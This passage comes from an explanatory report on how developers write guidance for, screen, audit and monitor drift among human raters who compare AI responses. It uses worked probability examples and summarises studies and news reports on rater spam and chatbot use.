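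Agreement rates can't show which version is better, as a made-up example illustrates. Suppose 100 letters each name two companies, and the second name is a mistake in 90 of them. Raters who apply the rule perfectly will agree on all 100 letters and choose the intended response for 90. If raters using the standard each choose the intended response 80 percent of the time, with independent errors, any two will agree on only about 68 letters, and each will be right on about 80. The rule does better on both measures, but a majority vote of three raters using the standard would match its accuracy, at about 90 letters.

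But if the second name is a mistake in only 60 of the 100 letters, raters who follow the rule will be right on just those 60. They will still agree on all 100, and training will reinforce their shared mistakes. Writing a rule makes sense when the developer knows following it leads to the right response in nearly every case it covers.

The developer could keep adding exceptions to the rule for recommendations, former employers, clients and parent companies, but the rule would still miss a letter that names the right company but the wrong job. The developer could instead add a limit to the standard, such as telling raters to mark down changes the user didn't request. That would cover the rewritten letter, but a literal rater might also apply the limit to the harmless note about the company name.

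Published guidelines often have problems of both kinds. *Defining and Detecting Vulnerability in Human Evaluation Guidelines* (Ruan, Wang and Wan, 2024) examined 227 sets of guidelines that researchers had given to people evaluating computer-generated text and found at least one defect in 77 percent. The most common defects were ambiguous definitions and unclear rating criteria, but missing edge cases and needlessly rigid instructions also counted. Guidelines taken from papers were more likely to neglect edge cases, while those that Ruan, Wang and Wan generated with GPT-3.5 were more likely to be too rigid. Trained students identified the defects by reading the guidelines, so the study doesn't measure how much the defects affected raters' consistency.

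### Worked examples and stated reasons

The usual compromise is to state the aim and add worked examples, sometimes with the reason for each answer. There is little evidence on how well this works, and the most relevant experiment had discouraging results for the use of examples.

Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP*, asked Mechanical Turk workers to mark the important words in short film reviews. The workers already knew whether each review's verdict was positive or negative. Some received a vague instruction to mark the parts that supported the verdict. Others received the same instruction with four worked examples, which marked either a few key words or longer phrases. Another group received a precise test, which counted a word as important if removing it would make the worker less confident about the verdict. Three workers marked each of 100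 reviews under each instruction.

Workers with the precise test agreed with each other most. Adding examples to the vague instruction didn't raise agreement, but it did change what workers marked. Those who saw examples with long phrases marked 45 percent of the words on average, compared with 32 percent for those given the same instruction without examples.

The precise test may also have changed the meaning of "important." One review called a film a masterpiece and one of the best of the year. If either phrase is removed, the other still makes the verdict obvious, so a worker who applied the test strictly might mark neither, even though both express the reviewer's opinion. Workers using this test marked 21 percent of the words, the lowest share under any instruction.

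Most of these results did not hold when Chiang and Lee repeated the experiment with common-sense questions. Workers agreed more on those questions in general, perhaps because the texts were shorter and the answers less a matter of taste. The examples came without explanations, so the experiment can't show whether explanations would have helped.

No published experiment appears to have tested whether stating reasons in guidance makes raters more consistent. Reasons might help because they can cover situations that an example doesn't. For the cover letter, the guidance could say that the response with the note is better because an application naming the wrong employer will probably fail, and because the response leaves the decision to the user. A rater could apply the first reason to a letter with the wrong job title, and could use the second to mark down a response that changes "helped organize"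 to "led."

Raters could still draw the wrong lesson from a single example, such as that longer responses are better or that they should reward any warning. Pairing it with a case where the opposite judgment is correct would make those mistakes less likely. OpenAI's 2022 instructions did something similar with the ordinary email reply and the email to Socrates. For cover letters, the second case could be the recommendation that properly names two companies, with the explanation that a warning would only waste the user's time. The developer would have to test raters on letters unlike either example to find out whether they had learned the reason or just memorized the two answers.

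## Screening, test items and audits

Raters can read guidance carefully and still misapply it, so developers check their work. They train and test raters before giving them real tasks, mix test items into the ordinary work and audit finished batches. Published accounts describe these steps in some detail, but none of the developers below set out to measure literal reading. This section therefore relies mostly on arithmetic and inference to estimate how their checks would work on conflict items.

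### Training and a shared pool of items

In OpenAI's summarization project, Stiennon and colleagues first compared many summaries themselves. They hired a few raters to do the same kind of work, discussed the disagreements, and then wrote instructions for a larger group.

New raters went through paid training on a shared set of summaries. For some comparisons, they learned immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. OpenAI kept the raters who met minimum standards for speed and for agreement with the researchers.

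Raters needed these explanations because OpenAI's written guidance listed six qualities of a good summary, roughly from most to least important, but gave no fixed rules for weighing one against another. Raters were to learn how to weigh them "through practice and feedback on our website."

For intent-first rating, such feedback could serve the same purpose as the explained examples discussed earlier, with the advantage that raters receive it immediately after a mistake.

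Raters also had to write down what they took each summary to mean before they saw the original post. Stiennon and colleagues found that this revealed ambiguities raters might have missed after reading the post, presumably because they would have used it to supply what the summary left out. A developer could similarly ask raters to write what the user seems to want before they see either response. Otherwise, a response that closely follows the wording may influence how they read the request. Nobody appears to have tested whether this makes raters less literal.

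Once the real work began, a single rater judged most comparisons, but about 10 to 20 percent of each rater's questions came from a shared pool. The researchers used the pool to measure agreement between raters and showed raters cases where they had disagreed. They also did the task themselves occasionally. They answered questions in a chat room and during office hours, sometimes discussed disagreements with a rater on a video call, and fired the lowest performers.

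A shared pool is a poor test of whether raters judge by intent, however. If one comparison in 20 is a conflict item, a rater who judges 1,000 comparisons will share only five to ten conflict items with colleagues. The pool also compares raters only with each other. If most of them read literally, the few who follow the guidance could abandon the correct reading when shown how they differ from the rest.

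OpenAI changed rater selection, training and feedback at the same time, so the project can't show which change raised agreement above its 2019 level.

### What a ten-item test can detect

*Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation*, by Li, Yu and colleagues at Meta (2023), describes an unusually strict entrance test for Mechanical Turk workers who would compare the team's model's responses with those of other models. Applicants had to live in one of six mainly English-speaking countries and have at least 1,000 approved tasks, with an approval rate of 99 percent or more. At first the researchers also required Amazon's "Master" qualification, but dropped it because those workers cost more and weren't significantly better.

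To build the test, the researchers took 200 prompts from Reddit and Stack Exchange and had a small model write two responses to each. Four researchers recorded which response they preferred. They kept ten items on which all four agreed, leaving out any where the agreed answer was "neither" or the choice was too easy.

On the form, applicants had to imagine that they needed help with the question themselves, choose the answer that satisfied their need, and explain each choice. To pass, an applicant had to agree with the researchers more than 85 percent of the time, with "neither" counting as half a match, and give reasons that made sense. Li and colleagues accepted 29 of 1,000 applicants.

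A score above 85 percent on a ten-item test requires at least nine points, which an applicant could earn with nine correct answers, or with eight correct answers and two answers of "neither." If we ignore "neither" answers, a rater who is right with probability p on each item passes with probability 10p⁹(1 − p) + p¹⁰.

| How often the rater is right | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1% |
| 75% | 24% |
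| 90% | 74% |
| 95% | 91% |

About a quarter of the raters who are right 75 percent of the time would pass the test, and about a quarter of those who are right 90 percent of the time would fail it. The effect on hiring depends on who applies. If 800 applicants are right 75 percent of the time and 200 are right 90 percent of the time, about 195 of the weaker group and 147 of the stronger group will pass, so most of those hired will be from the weaker group.

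A longer test helps somewhat. With 20 items and a pass mark of 18, the weaker raters pass only 9 percent of the time, but the stronger ones still fail about a third of the time.

Only 2.9 percent of Meta's applicants passed, far fewer than these figures would suggest. If all applicants had been equally good and the researchers had rejected nobody over the reasons they gave for their answers, that pass rate would mean applicants were right only about 56 percent of the time. This is barely better than guessing, on items where four researchers had all agreed. More likely, many applicants rushed or guessed, and the check on reasons removed others. The test may mostly have separated people who read the responses from people who didn't, which is useful but is little evidence of how the successful applicants interpret requests.

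### Audits of finished batches

A rater can pass an entrance test and then stop trying, so developers also check completed work. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) describes a Peking University project that labeled data the same way as BeaverTails. A labeling firm found about 200 candidates and kept the 70 who matched the researchers' answer key at least 90 percent of the time.

Each batch of work then went through two checks:

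1. The firm's own quality team reviewed the batch, using standards that the researchers had supplied.
2. The researchers examined at least 10 percent of the items. They accepted the batch only if agreement reached 90 percent, and at least two of them had to approve a rejection.

The firm's quality team also collected raters' questions and discussed them with the researchers, on some days in daily meetings.

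Researchers can misjudge a batch when they audit only a sample, though they usually won't if the sample is large enough. If they audit 100 items from a batch of 1,000, the batch has about a 10 percent chance of passing when they would agree with 85 percent of the whole batch, and about an 82 percent chance when they would agree with 92 percent.

The audit is much less sensitive to literal reading. Suppose 5 percent of the items are conflict items, and raters take all of them literally but match the researchers on 97 percent of the rest. Overall agreement is about 92 percent, so the batch will usually pass. The researchers will have disagreed with the raters on about five conflict items, but those disagreements will be mixed in with about three ordinary mistakes.

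Dai and colleagues chose not to require complete agreement because they thought it unrealistic and too expensive. They also warned that it could introduce the research team's own biases into the data. A 90 percent threshold can have the same effect to a lesser degree, because a firm whose batches must satisfy the researchers has an incentive to learn their preferences. This helps intent-first rating if the researchers judge intent well, but harms it if they favor kinds of answers that users don't.

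So that a rater's answer doesn't sway them, researchers can judge each sampled item first and look at the rater's choice afterward.

### What these checks select for

Developers also mix gold items into ordinary work so that raters don't know when they're being tested. *Towards a Shared Rubric for Dataset Annotation* (Greene, 2021), written by an Adobe employee, proposes a scorecard for comparing labeling firms. Its "good" practices include regularly adding items with known answers and using statistical tests and internet addresses to find bots or raters who collude. Its "poor" practices include identifying unreliable raters only by simple agreement rates and rejecting minority opinions without trying to find out why people disagreed. These grades are one practitioner's opinion, based on what he had seen labeling firms do, not on an experiment.

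When researchers choose gold items, they may leave out the cases that matter most for judging intent. Requiring several researchers to agree on an answer makes the answer key more trustworthy, but it also removes items that careful people dispute, and items where intent and literal wording conflict are often disputed.

A made-up example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose four researchers independently judge 1,000 candidate items, 100 of which are conflict items. Each researcher has a 70 percent chance of picking the intended response on a conflict item and a 90 percent chance of picking the better response on an ordinary item. All four will agree on about 590 of the ordinary items but only about 25 of the conflict items. Keeping only these items reduces the share of conflict items from 10 percent to 4 percent, and a ten-item test drawn from them at random will contain no conflict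 items about two-thirds of the time.

Some items where intent conflicts with literal wording would remain. For example, four researchers would surely agree that a user who asks "Do you know any good lentil recipes?" wants a recipe. But nearly every rater would get that right too, so the item wouldn't identify raters who read literally in harder cases.

Rewarding raters for matching an answer key or a colleague's rating could also push them toward judging by literal wording. This is an inference from the coordination game described earlier, in which players judged rules rather than AI responses.

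Firing raters for low agreement may not improve the data much. When Stiennon and colleagues left out the work of raters who agreed with others less often, their reward model did not become more accurate. They also worked out how confident each rater had to be before they could expect 80 percent agreement with that rater's choices. Choices below this threshold were less useful for training, but including them was still better than leaving them out.

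There are ordinary statistical reasons for this. A rater who is right 65 percent of the time provides roughly a quarter as much information per comparison as one who is right 80 percent of the time, so removing the weaker rater still loses some information. OpenAI had already fired its worst performers, so the remaining raters may not have differed enough for removing some of them to matter.

The result is a reason for developers to be cautious about removing raters who disagree, but it doesn't show that low-agreement raters were as good at judging intent. The researchers apparently measured the reward model's accuracy against choices by the same pool of raters, so a habit shared by the whole pool would count as correct.

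### Tests that include conflict items

Adding one or two conflict items to an ordinary screen would do little to separate literal raters from intent-first ones. Suppose two raters each get 90 percent of ordinary items right, but on conflict items the literal rater picks the intended response 30 percent of the time and the intent-first rater 70 percent. On a ten-item test with two conflict items and a pass mark of nine, the literal rater would pass about 25 percent of the time and the intent-first rater about 58 percent, so the test would also turn away many good raters.

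A separate set of conflict items with its own pass mark works much better. If the same two raters judge ten conflict items and need six right to pass, the literal rater passes about 5 percent of the time and the intent-first rater about 85 percent. A lower pass mark suits these items because even good raters often get them wrong.

The developer still needs an answer key that doesn't leave out every disputed item. Discussion could help, because OpenAI's researchers reached about 95 percent agreement on comparisons they had discussed. A developer could have researchers judge each candidate item alone, discuss their differences, and keep the item if they then agree and can write down why. This would admit items that some researchers got wrong at first, which are probably the ones that raters get wrong too. Researchers might defer to the most senior person, so a researcher who took no part in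 the discussion could check whether the written reason is convincing.

Raters should also give reasons. In the earlier example, a user wanted an email cut to one paragraph so that a manager could read it at a glance. A rater who prefers the dense 200-word paragraph might write "the user asked for one paragraph," which suggests they never considered the manager. Another rater who makes the same choice might write that the manager's office accepts only single-paragraph summaries. That guess is strange, but it does consider the user's purpose, so this rater probably needs different feedback from the first.

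Reading raters' reasons takes time, and a fluent writer may get more credit than a careful rater who writes badly. Asking for reasons on conflict items in training and occasional tests would make more sense than asking for them on every comparison.

Some requests should have more than one accepted answer. With the earlier request "Can you check this?", for example, marking either reading wrong would teach raters to guess what the researchers had in mind. Meta made a small allowance for this by giving half credit for "neither". Greene's scorecard also supports letting raters say they can't answer. But if the developer accepts too many answers, nobody will fail the test, so the key should accept only one response when the guidance clearly favors it.

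The test also needs items where looking past the wording is a mistake, such as the recommendation letter that properly names two companies. Otherwise a rater could pass by always choosing the response with a warning.

These designs follow from the weaknesses of ordinary tests, but no published study appears to have compared them with a standard screen.

### Spam, sabotage and chatbots

All these checks rely on raters trying to do the work. Recent reporting gives reason to doubt that they are, although most of it comes from anonymous workers and none of it shows how common the problem is.

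Scale AI is the best-known case. *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into* (Landymore) summarizes a 2025 investigation by *Inc.* magazine into the firm's work for Google between March 2023 and April 2024. Google's project was supposed to use subject experts. According to internal documents and former contractors, large numbers of people instead submitted gibberish, false information and reasoning written by a chatbot, and often got paid for it. A former manager told *Inc.* that nobody verified workers' degrees and that the company once assigned 800 spammers to the manager's team. Some people Scale caught returned using software that hid their location. Scale disputed the story, telling *Inc.* it had clear safeguards to remove spam before work reached customers.

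Agreement between raters falls when some of them answer without reading. If careful raters agree 77 percent of the time and one rater in ten chooses at random, agreement across the pool drops to about 72 percent. Some of what looks like honest disagreement may therefore be inattention.

Random answers would also distort a count of literal readings, because someone who clicks at random will pick the literal response on about half of the conflict items. A developer needs to include some easy ordinary items as well, since a literal rater will get those right and a random rater will miss about half.

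If a rater returns under a new account and judges the same item again, the developer will count two matching answers from one person as agreement between two raters.

Leaked documents could make checks easier to game. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* reports that Business Insider found 85 Scale AI documents that anyone with the link could open and, in some cases, edit. They included training data and at least seven confidential instruction manuals for Google projects. A leaked manual does limited harm to a test because raters are supposed to know their instructions, but a leaked answer key would make the test worthless because applicants could score 100 percent without using any judgment.

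In *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) interviewed a contractor who had worked for several AI companies and said they either chose responses at random or deliberately picked the worst one. Picking the worst one on purpose makes ratings less accurate than guessing. If one rater in ten always reversed their honest choice and the rest agreed 77 percent of the time, overall agreement would fall to about 67 percent. Entrance tests would not screen out such raters, because anyone who can reliably choose the worse response can also identify the better one. Gold items would catch such raters only if the raters couldn't tell them from ordinary items.

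Cox also spoke to three contractors working on OpenAI projects, some of which involve more than ten thousand people. Two of them said that contractors had lost their jobs for using AI. One admitted using it and shared an apparent termination letter about the "authenticity" of their work. Mercor, which employed two of the three, told Cox that its contracts prohibit using language models to complete projects and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has done so.

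One internal document that Cox obtained bars contractors who review other people's work from using AI or AI-detection software, which it describes as unreliable. Scale's supervisors on the Google project, by contrast, were advised to use a detector. OpenAI's reviewers look for repetitive wording, punctuation typical of AI and very fast work. They may not tell raters what made them suspicious, in case the raters learn to hide it.

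Most of these clues are in written text, so when a rater only picks one of two responses, speed may be the only clue left. A chatbot can also write the reasons that an entrance test like Meta's requires, so asking for reasons is a weaker check now than it was in 2023. A live conversation, such as OpenAI's video calls with raters, would be harder to fake.

Workers say it is easy to use AI without getting caught. In June 2026, HuffPost Greece's *«Αιμομιξία» στην Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* ("Inbreeding" in Artificial Intelligence) relayed *New Scientist* interviews with people who train AI systems. One said that only the most careless get caught, because anyone can tell a chatbot to avoid the usual signs. Another had used AI against the rules before being promoted to catch others who did. His company took screenshots of workers' computers at random moments, which sometimes showed ChatGPT open in another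 tab.

A third worker, terrified of losing her income, first asked a chatbot to check her work against the guidelines and later ran everything through one. Her case is the most relevant to intent-first guidance, because a conscientious rater who is afraid of failing an audit may let a chatbot decide what the guidance means. The rater's answers would then follow the chatbot's reading, and the language models in the rule experiments gave at least as much weight to literal wording as people did.

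Chatbots can also raise agreement without improving anyone's judgment. Suppose unaided raters agree with each other, and with a particular chatbot, 73 percent of the time. If half of them start copying that chatbot's choices, and it always gives the same answer to the same item, agreement between raters rises to about 80 percent. Taking a majority vote of three raters doesn't help if two of them copied the same chatbot, because their copied answer then decides the result.

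The OpenAI and Anthropic figures from 2019 to 2022 predate ChatGPT, so this kind of copying can't explain them. A developer who sees unusually high agreement in newer data should check whether the raters reached it independently. One test is to run the same items through popular chatbots and see whether some raters match one chatbot far more closely than they match their colleagues.

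## How ratings change over time

Suppose a developer checks its raters every week, and their agreement with the researchers falls from 80 to 70 percent over three months. The raters may have adopted a different standard or become tired. The developer may have rewritten the guidance or hired new raters. The model may also have improved so much that its responses are harder to tell apart.

Rater drift is a change over time in how a rater, or a pool of raters, applies the same guidance. No published study appears to have tracked whether raters told to judge by intent drift toward literal readings. The evidence below comes mostly from people who labeled texts or images twice and from people who score exam essays.

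A developer can often tell the causes apart by having raters judge old items again and noting who changed and when.

| What changed | Old items judged again | New items | Who and when |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rater's standard | Answers shift in one direction | The same shift | Some raters, often gradually |
| A rater's alertness | More errors of every kind, even on easy items | More errors | Late in a session, with recovery after rest |
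| A rater's skill | Answers move closer to the researchers' | The same, if the lesson carries over | Mostly new raters |
| The guidance | Answers change where the text changed | The same change | Everyone, from the day it takes effect |
| The pool of raters | Returning raters answer as before | The pool's average moves | When people join or leave |
| The difficulty of the responses | No change | Agreement falls or rises | Everyone, when the model or the requests change |

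Harder responses could explain the whole drop in agreement. If raters agree with researchers on 85 percent of easy items and 65 percent of hard ones, overall agreement is 80 percent when three-quarters of the items are easy and 70 percent when only a quarter are. The 85 and 65 percent figures are close to the extremes in OpenAI's summarization project. A developer that keeps collecting ratings while its model improves should expect some change like this.

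### Raters against their own earlier answers

Raters sometimes change their answers even when their standards haven't drifted. *Consistency is Key* (Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues, 2023) measured how inconsistent people are by having sixteen Prolific workers label the same texts twice, two weeks apart. They labeled 50 texts for each of four language tasks, such as judging whether a post was offensive.

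The workers repeated their own earlier answers 74.2 percent of the time and agreed with each other 66.7 percent of the time. A single worker answering twice would therefore produce most of the disagreement seen between workers. Each worker repeated between 67.5 and 81.5 percent of their answers, so a few careless people don't account for this.

The researchers had chosen texts that earlier annotators disagreed about, so workers would probably be more consistent on ordinary items. The interval between ratings also matters. Abercrombie and colleagues searched more than 80,000 papers on language processing and found only 56 that reported how well annotators agreed with themselves. Most of the studies that gave an interval had repeated the items within the same session, when people may remember their answers. In two studies that compared different intervals, consistency fell as the interval grew,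 which either drift or fading memory could explain.

Preferences between AI responses are no more stable. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten people judged the same pairs again after only three days and made the same choice 68 percent of the time. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two responses were, then rated some pairs again after a delay with the order reversed. They gave the same rating for overall similarity in 16 of 24 cases, and for similarity of meaning in 19 of 24.

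Expertise and familiarity with the instructions don't guarantee stable ratings either. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026), an expert divided three Sumerian myths into segments and labeled each segment's role in the story, using a scheme the expert had designed. The expert did this three times, at intervals of five weeks to ten months. The divisions mostly stayed in similar places, but chance-corrected agreement between the expert's labels on different occasions was only 0.17 to 0.29. The study covers a single reader doing an unusually interpretive task, so it is weak evidence about contract raters.

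Abercrombie and colleagues proposed combining self-agreement with inter-rater agreement to diagnose why raters disagree. If raters repeat their own answers but differ from each other, they probably hold different but settled views. If they differ from each other and also change their own answers, the item may be ambiguous or the work careless. The researchers thought raters would rarely agree with each other but not with their earlier selves. A change in guidance should produce that pattern, because raters would all replace their old answers with the same new ones.

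Testing did not support this diagnosis. Two postdoctoral researchers tried to label the items as ambiguous, subjective or straightforward, but had trouble agreeing. Their final labels, settled by discussion, didn't explain which items the workers had rated inconsistently. Self-agreement can therefore show how much ordinary inconsistency to expect, but it is a weak guide to the cause.

### Tiredness within a session

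Tiredness can change ratings within an hour. CIFAR-10H is a dataset of image labels that records each person's answers in order. Each person labeled 200 pictures, with ten attention checks mixed in. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) describes one person whose labels were nearly perfect for about 120 pictures and then got much worse, and who passed only six of the checks. Another improved at first, got worse in the second half and then partly recovered, but passed eight checks, so an attention check would probably have missed the change.

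The researchers picked these people because their accuracy changed, so the sample doesn't show how common such changes are. Image labels are easier to study than judgments of intent because most pictures have a clear right answer.

*Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) looked for signs of fatigue in the sequence of sentiment labels that three annotators gave to successive batches of texts. The average length of a run of identical labels grew from about 1.4–1.5 in the training batch to 1.7–1.9 by the sixth or seventh batch, although the trend was weak for one annotator. Runs of five or more became more common in the batches where agreement fell most steeply.

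A change in the texts could also have lengthened the runs. If each label is independent of the one before, the average run is 1/(1 − s), where s is the chance that two labels match. With three equally common labels, the average is 1.5. If one label rises to 60 percent and the others fall to 20 percent each, the average rises to about 1.8 without any rater fatigue.

Response comparisons offer a cleaner test of whether raters are paying attention. If the developer puts each pair in random order and raters must choose one, an attentive rater will pick the left-hand response about half the time. Runs of choices on the same side should then average two choices in length. Much longer runs suggest that the rater is clicking without reading, although normal runs don't prove that the rater is alert.

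Statistical models designed to find tired raters may miss them. In *Detecting differential rater functioning over time (DRIFT) using a Rasch multi-faceted rating*, Wolfe, Moulder and Myford (2001) tested such a model on simulated scores, where they knew which raters had changed. The model detected the effects of tiredness or practice more than half the time only when those effects were very large.

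### Learning the intent or the researchers' habits

Practice can make raters faster without making them agree more. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026), people labeled techniques of social influence in texts, did a long stretch of further annotation, and then labeled the original texts again. Their average time per text fell from 6.56 to 5.86 minutes, but chance-corrected agreement between annotators barely changed, from 0.319 to 0.327. Their agreement with their own earlier labels was 0.442. Some of the changed labels could be improvements, since annotators who learn from practice may correct their earlier answers.

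By contrast, agreement in the BeaverTails audits rose sharply over two months. The raters may have come to understand the guidance better, or they may have learned what the researchers tended to accept. If the researchers dislike any addition the user didn't request, raters they repeatedly correct will learn to reject the useful note about the wrong company name, and the higher agreement will look like an improvement.

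To tell whether raters are learning what users mean or only the researchers' habits, the developer needs answers from someone who hasn't been giving the feedback, ideally the people who wrote the requests. If raters are learning what users mean, their agreement with those people should rise along with their agreement with the researchers. If only agreement with the researchers rises, the raters are probably learning the researchers' habits.

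The items should be new as well. In *Common Law Annotations* (2023), Lee, DeLucia and colleagues had pairs of researchers discuss their disagreements and rejudge the same items until they agreed well enough. Their agreement fell when they moved on to new items. They had learned the cases they discussed better than they had learned the general task.

### Drift in essay scoring

Examination boards have studied drift for much longer than AI developers, because equally good essays should get the same mark whether a rater reads them on the first day or the last. In *Monitoring Rater Performance Over Time* (2009), Myford and Wolfe analyzed scores from a 2002 Advanced Placement English exam, which American high school students can take for college credit. As scoring went on, some raters' accuracy changed significantly, and others changed how they used the points on the scale.

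Drift can also continue for years. *The longitudinal stability of rating characteristics in an EFL examination* (2020) followed a large group of raters on a national English exam from 2002 to 2014. Individual raters' severity and consistency were unstable, so it was hard to predict how a rater would score the next exam. Records of past performance became less useful as raters joined and left the group.

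Researchers usually estimate drift with a statistical model that separates an essay's quality from the rater's severity. In the simplest case, where an essay either passes or fails, the model in Uto's *A Bayesian many-facet Rasch model with Markov modeling for rater severity drift* (2022) gives the chance of a pass as 1/(1 + e^−1.7(θ − β)), where θ is the writer's ability and β is the rater's severity on that day. When the two are equal, the essay has a 50 percent chance of passing. If the rater becomes half a unit more severe, the chance drops to about 30 percent.

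Earlier models estimated a rater's severity separately for each day or session. Uto assumes that a rater's severity usually stays close to its previous value, because earlier studies found that raters who drift tend to do so gradually. The model also estimates how much each rater's severity varies over time, so it can represent one rater drifting while another stays steady.

Changes in how raters score can have little effect on students' results. In *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program*, the scoring company Measurement Inc. reports from its own research that raters became slightly more severe on some aspects of essays and moderately more lenient on others. The estimated effect on a student's total was less than one point, on tests whose scales spanned 432 to 582 points. The company has an interest in reporting stable scores, but the result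 is plausible because opposite changes partly cancel out. Overall agreement on AI responses could hide drift in the same way if raters became more literal but also better at spotting factual errors.

Scoring essays resembles rating AI responses in that raters read unfamiliar texts for hours and apply written criteria that leave room for judgment. However, much of the essay research is about how strictly raters score, which matters less when a rater compares two responses. A rater who becomes stricter and takes a point off both will still prefer the same one.

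Drift in a single criterion doesn't cancel out like this. In the cover letter example, a rater who grows more impatient with additions will mark down B, which has the extra note, but not A. The finding about how essay raters use a scale also applies to forms like NVIDIA's, where raters say how strongly they prefer one response over the other. A rater could start choosing "much better" more often without changing which response they prefer.

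The effect of what a rater has just read can also look like drift. *Sequential Effects in Essay Ratings* distinguishes contrast, in which an essay seems better after a poor one, from assimilation, in which a poor essay lowers the next one's score. Similarly, a rater who has just seen five pointless warnings may judge a useful one too harshly. Putting items in random order prevents such effects from building up in one part of the work.

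### New guidance and new raters

OpenAI changed its priorities for rating InstructGPT's responses, so a rater who followed both sets of instructions perfectly would have changed some ratings. A simple repeat test would have counted those changes as inconsistency.

Some of Google's raters have complained that guidelines changed too fast for them to apply consistently, but their complaints don't show how much the changes affected their ratings. A developer could find out by recording which version of the guidance applied to each rating and, when it introduces a new version, keeping a randomly chosen group on the old one for a week. Both groups would be equally tired and would see equally difficult items, so any difference between their ratings would come from the new text.

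*Common Law Annotations* shows how much can depend on who writes the guidance. Lee and colleagues gave six pairs of researchers the same brief definitions of appropriateness, information content and humanlikeness in a chatbot's replies. Each pair scored replies from 1 to 5, discussed disagreements in recorded 30-minute meetings and wrote its own guidelines. Two pairs rescored the same 50 items until their chance-corrected agreement reached 0.7. The other four scored new items after each discussion, and none reached 0.7.

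The pairs developed different rules. For information content, one pair looked at how specific a reply was, while another considered its length and correctness. The paper's title compares this to common law, in which each country's courts build their own precedents.

Mechanical Turk workers then scored 400 replies using one pair's guidelines. The table gives chance-corrected agreement between workers who used the same guidelines and workers who used different ones.

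| Workers compared | Appropriateness | Information content | Humanlikeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both used Group 1's guidelines | 0.37 | 0.09 | 0.19 |
| Both used Group 2's guidelines | 0.58 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| One used Group 1's, one Group 2's | 0.37 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| Same guidelines, average of Groups 3–6 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.37 |
| Different guidelines, average of Groups 3–6 | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.22 |

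Lee and colleagues conclude that a research group can raise its own agreement while its judgments diverge from those of other groups. The workers' results only partly support this. In Groups 3 to 6, agreement on appropriateness differed little between workers with the same guidelines and workers with different ones, perhaps because people already share an idea of what appropriateness means. Agreement on information content and humanlikeness was higher with the same guidelines, but much of that gap comes from Group 4, whose workers agreed unusually well. Without Group 4, there is still a gap on humanlikeness, but the gap on information content disappears, with agreement at 0.23 for the same guidelines and 0.26 for different ones.

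The workers also had to pass a pilot test by agreeing with the researchers at a level above 0.7. Under the simple model used earlier, workers who meet that standard should agree with each other at 0.49 or higher. In five of the six groups, the workers' agreement, averaged over the three qualities, was lower than this. The model is rough for five-point scores, but some workers may have passed by luck or taken less care once they were accepted.

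All the groups started from the same definitions, so the study measures differences between groups, not changes over time. It suggests what could happen if a developer started again with a new team. OpenAI's answers in its raters' chat room served as a kind of precedent, and a new team given only the written instructions would have had to work out many of those cases itself.

Ratings can shift when the raters change, even when the items stay the same. In *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024), trained internal annotators and people hired from the general public judged the same 209 pairs of responses as better, worse or equal. The internal group agreed with GPT-4's judgments 64 percent of the time and the external group 44 percent. A developer that measured agreement with GPT-4 and replaced the internal group with the external one would see a drop of 20 percentage points, even if no individual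 rater's judgments had changed.

### Monitoring drift with repeated items

To detect drift, a developer can mix old items into ordinary work without telling raters which ones they are. If the agreement rate is p across n items, its standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). For 40 items and 80 percent agreement, that is 6.3 percentage points.

A fall to 70 percent in one week would be only 1.6 standard errors. Even if the pool hadn't changed, a drop that large would occur about one week in 12. After four weeks there would be 160 items and a standard error of 3.2 points, so the same drop would be hard to attribute to chance. This assumes the developer knows the earlier rate was 80 percent. If that figure also came from 160 items, the standard error of the difference would be about 4.8 points, and the evidence would be much weaker.

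Drift toward literal readings takes longer to detect. Suppose four of the 40 items repeated each week are conflict items, and raters go from choosing the literal response on 30 percent of them to 50 percent. Total agreement would fall by only two points. Even if the developer looked only at the conflict items and knew the earlier rate exactly, it would need about five weeks of ratings for the change to reach two standard errors. If 20 of the 40 items were conflict items, it would need about one week.

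However, changing the mix of repeated items can look like drift. *Properties of Three Statistics Used to Monitor the Quality of Constructed-Response Scoring* (McClellan, Donoghue and Gladkova, 2023) gives an example from exam marking. Raters give the higher of two scores to 80 percent of papers, and a second rater confirms 90 percent of the high scores and 60 percent of the low ones. Overall agreement is 84 percent, or 0.50 after correction for chance. If high-scoring papers make up 90 percent of those chosen for rescoring, and raters score just as they did before, agreement rises to 87 percent but the corrected figure falls to 0.41.

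McClellan and colleagues recommend grouping papers by their original score and checking how the scores in each group change. For conflict items, a developer would count how often raters switch away from the intended response and how often they switch away from the literal one. Ordinary inconsistency produces changes in both directions, so an unusual number of moves toward the literal response is better evidence of drift than a low rate of agreement with the original ratings.

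*I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of a writing habit in research papers, used hidden repeats in this way. One annotator kept 61 of 80 labels. Three changed to "annoying" and four changed from it, so there was no sign of drift in that judgment. The other annotator kept 67 labels. Two changed to "annoying" and none changed from it, but two changes are too few to interpret. However, this annotator labeled two batches on different days, and the rate of "annoying" labels for papers from 2026 rose from 5.6 percent in one batch to 10.0 percent in the next. The rate was flat within each batch, so the repeats alone could easily have missed a change between batches.

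Repeating only the items that a rater got right the first time creates a false decline. A rater who has an 80 percent chance of being right on every item will score 100 percent on the original answers, because the items were chosen that way, and about 80 percent on the repeats. Checking many raters separately also produces false alarms. If a developer checks 40 stable raters each week and flags anyone whose agreement has fallen by two standard errors, it will flag about one of them a week by chance.

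Raters may also remember an item or discuss it with colleagues. The developer can fix the answers to some items at the start of the project and hold those items back from raters until months later. If raters judged similar items at the start, the developer can use the reserved ones to check whether the pool still judges the same way, though not whether an individual rater has changed an answer.

The researchers who wrote the answers can also drift. They should judge some of the old items again without seeing their original choices, because a fall in agreement could mean that the researchers' judgments changed rather than the raters'.

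## Time limits and pay

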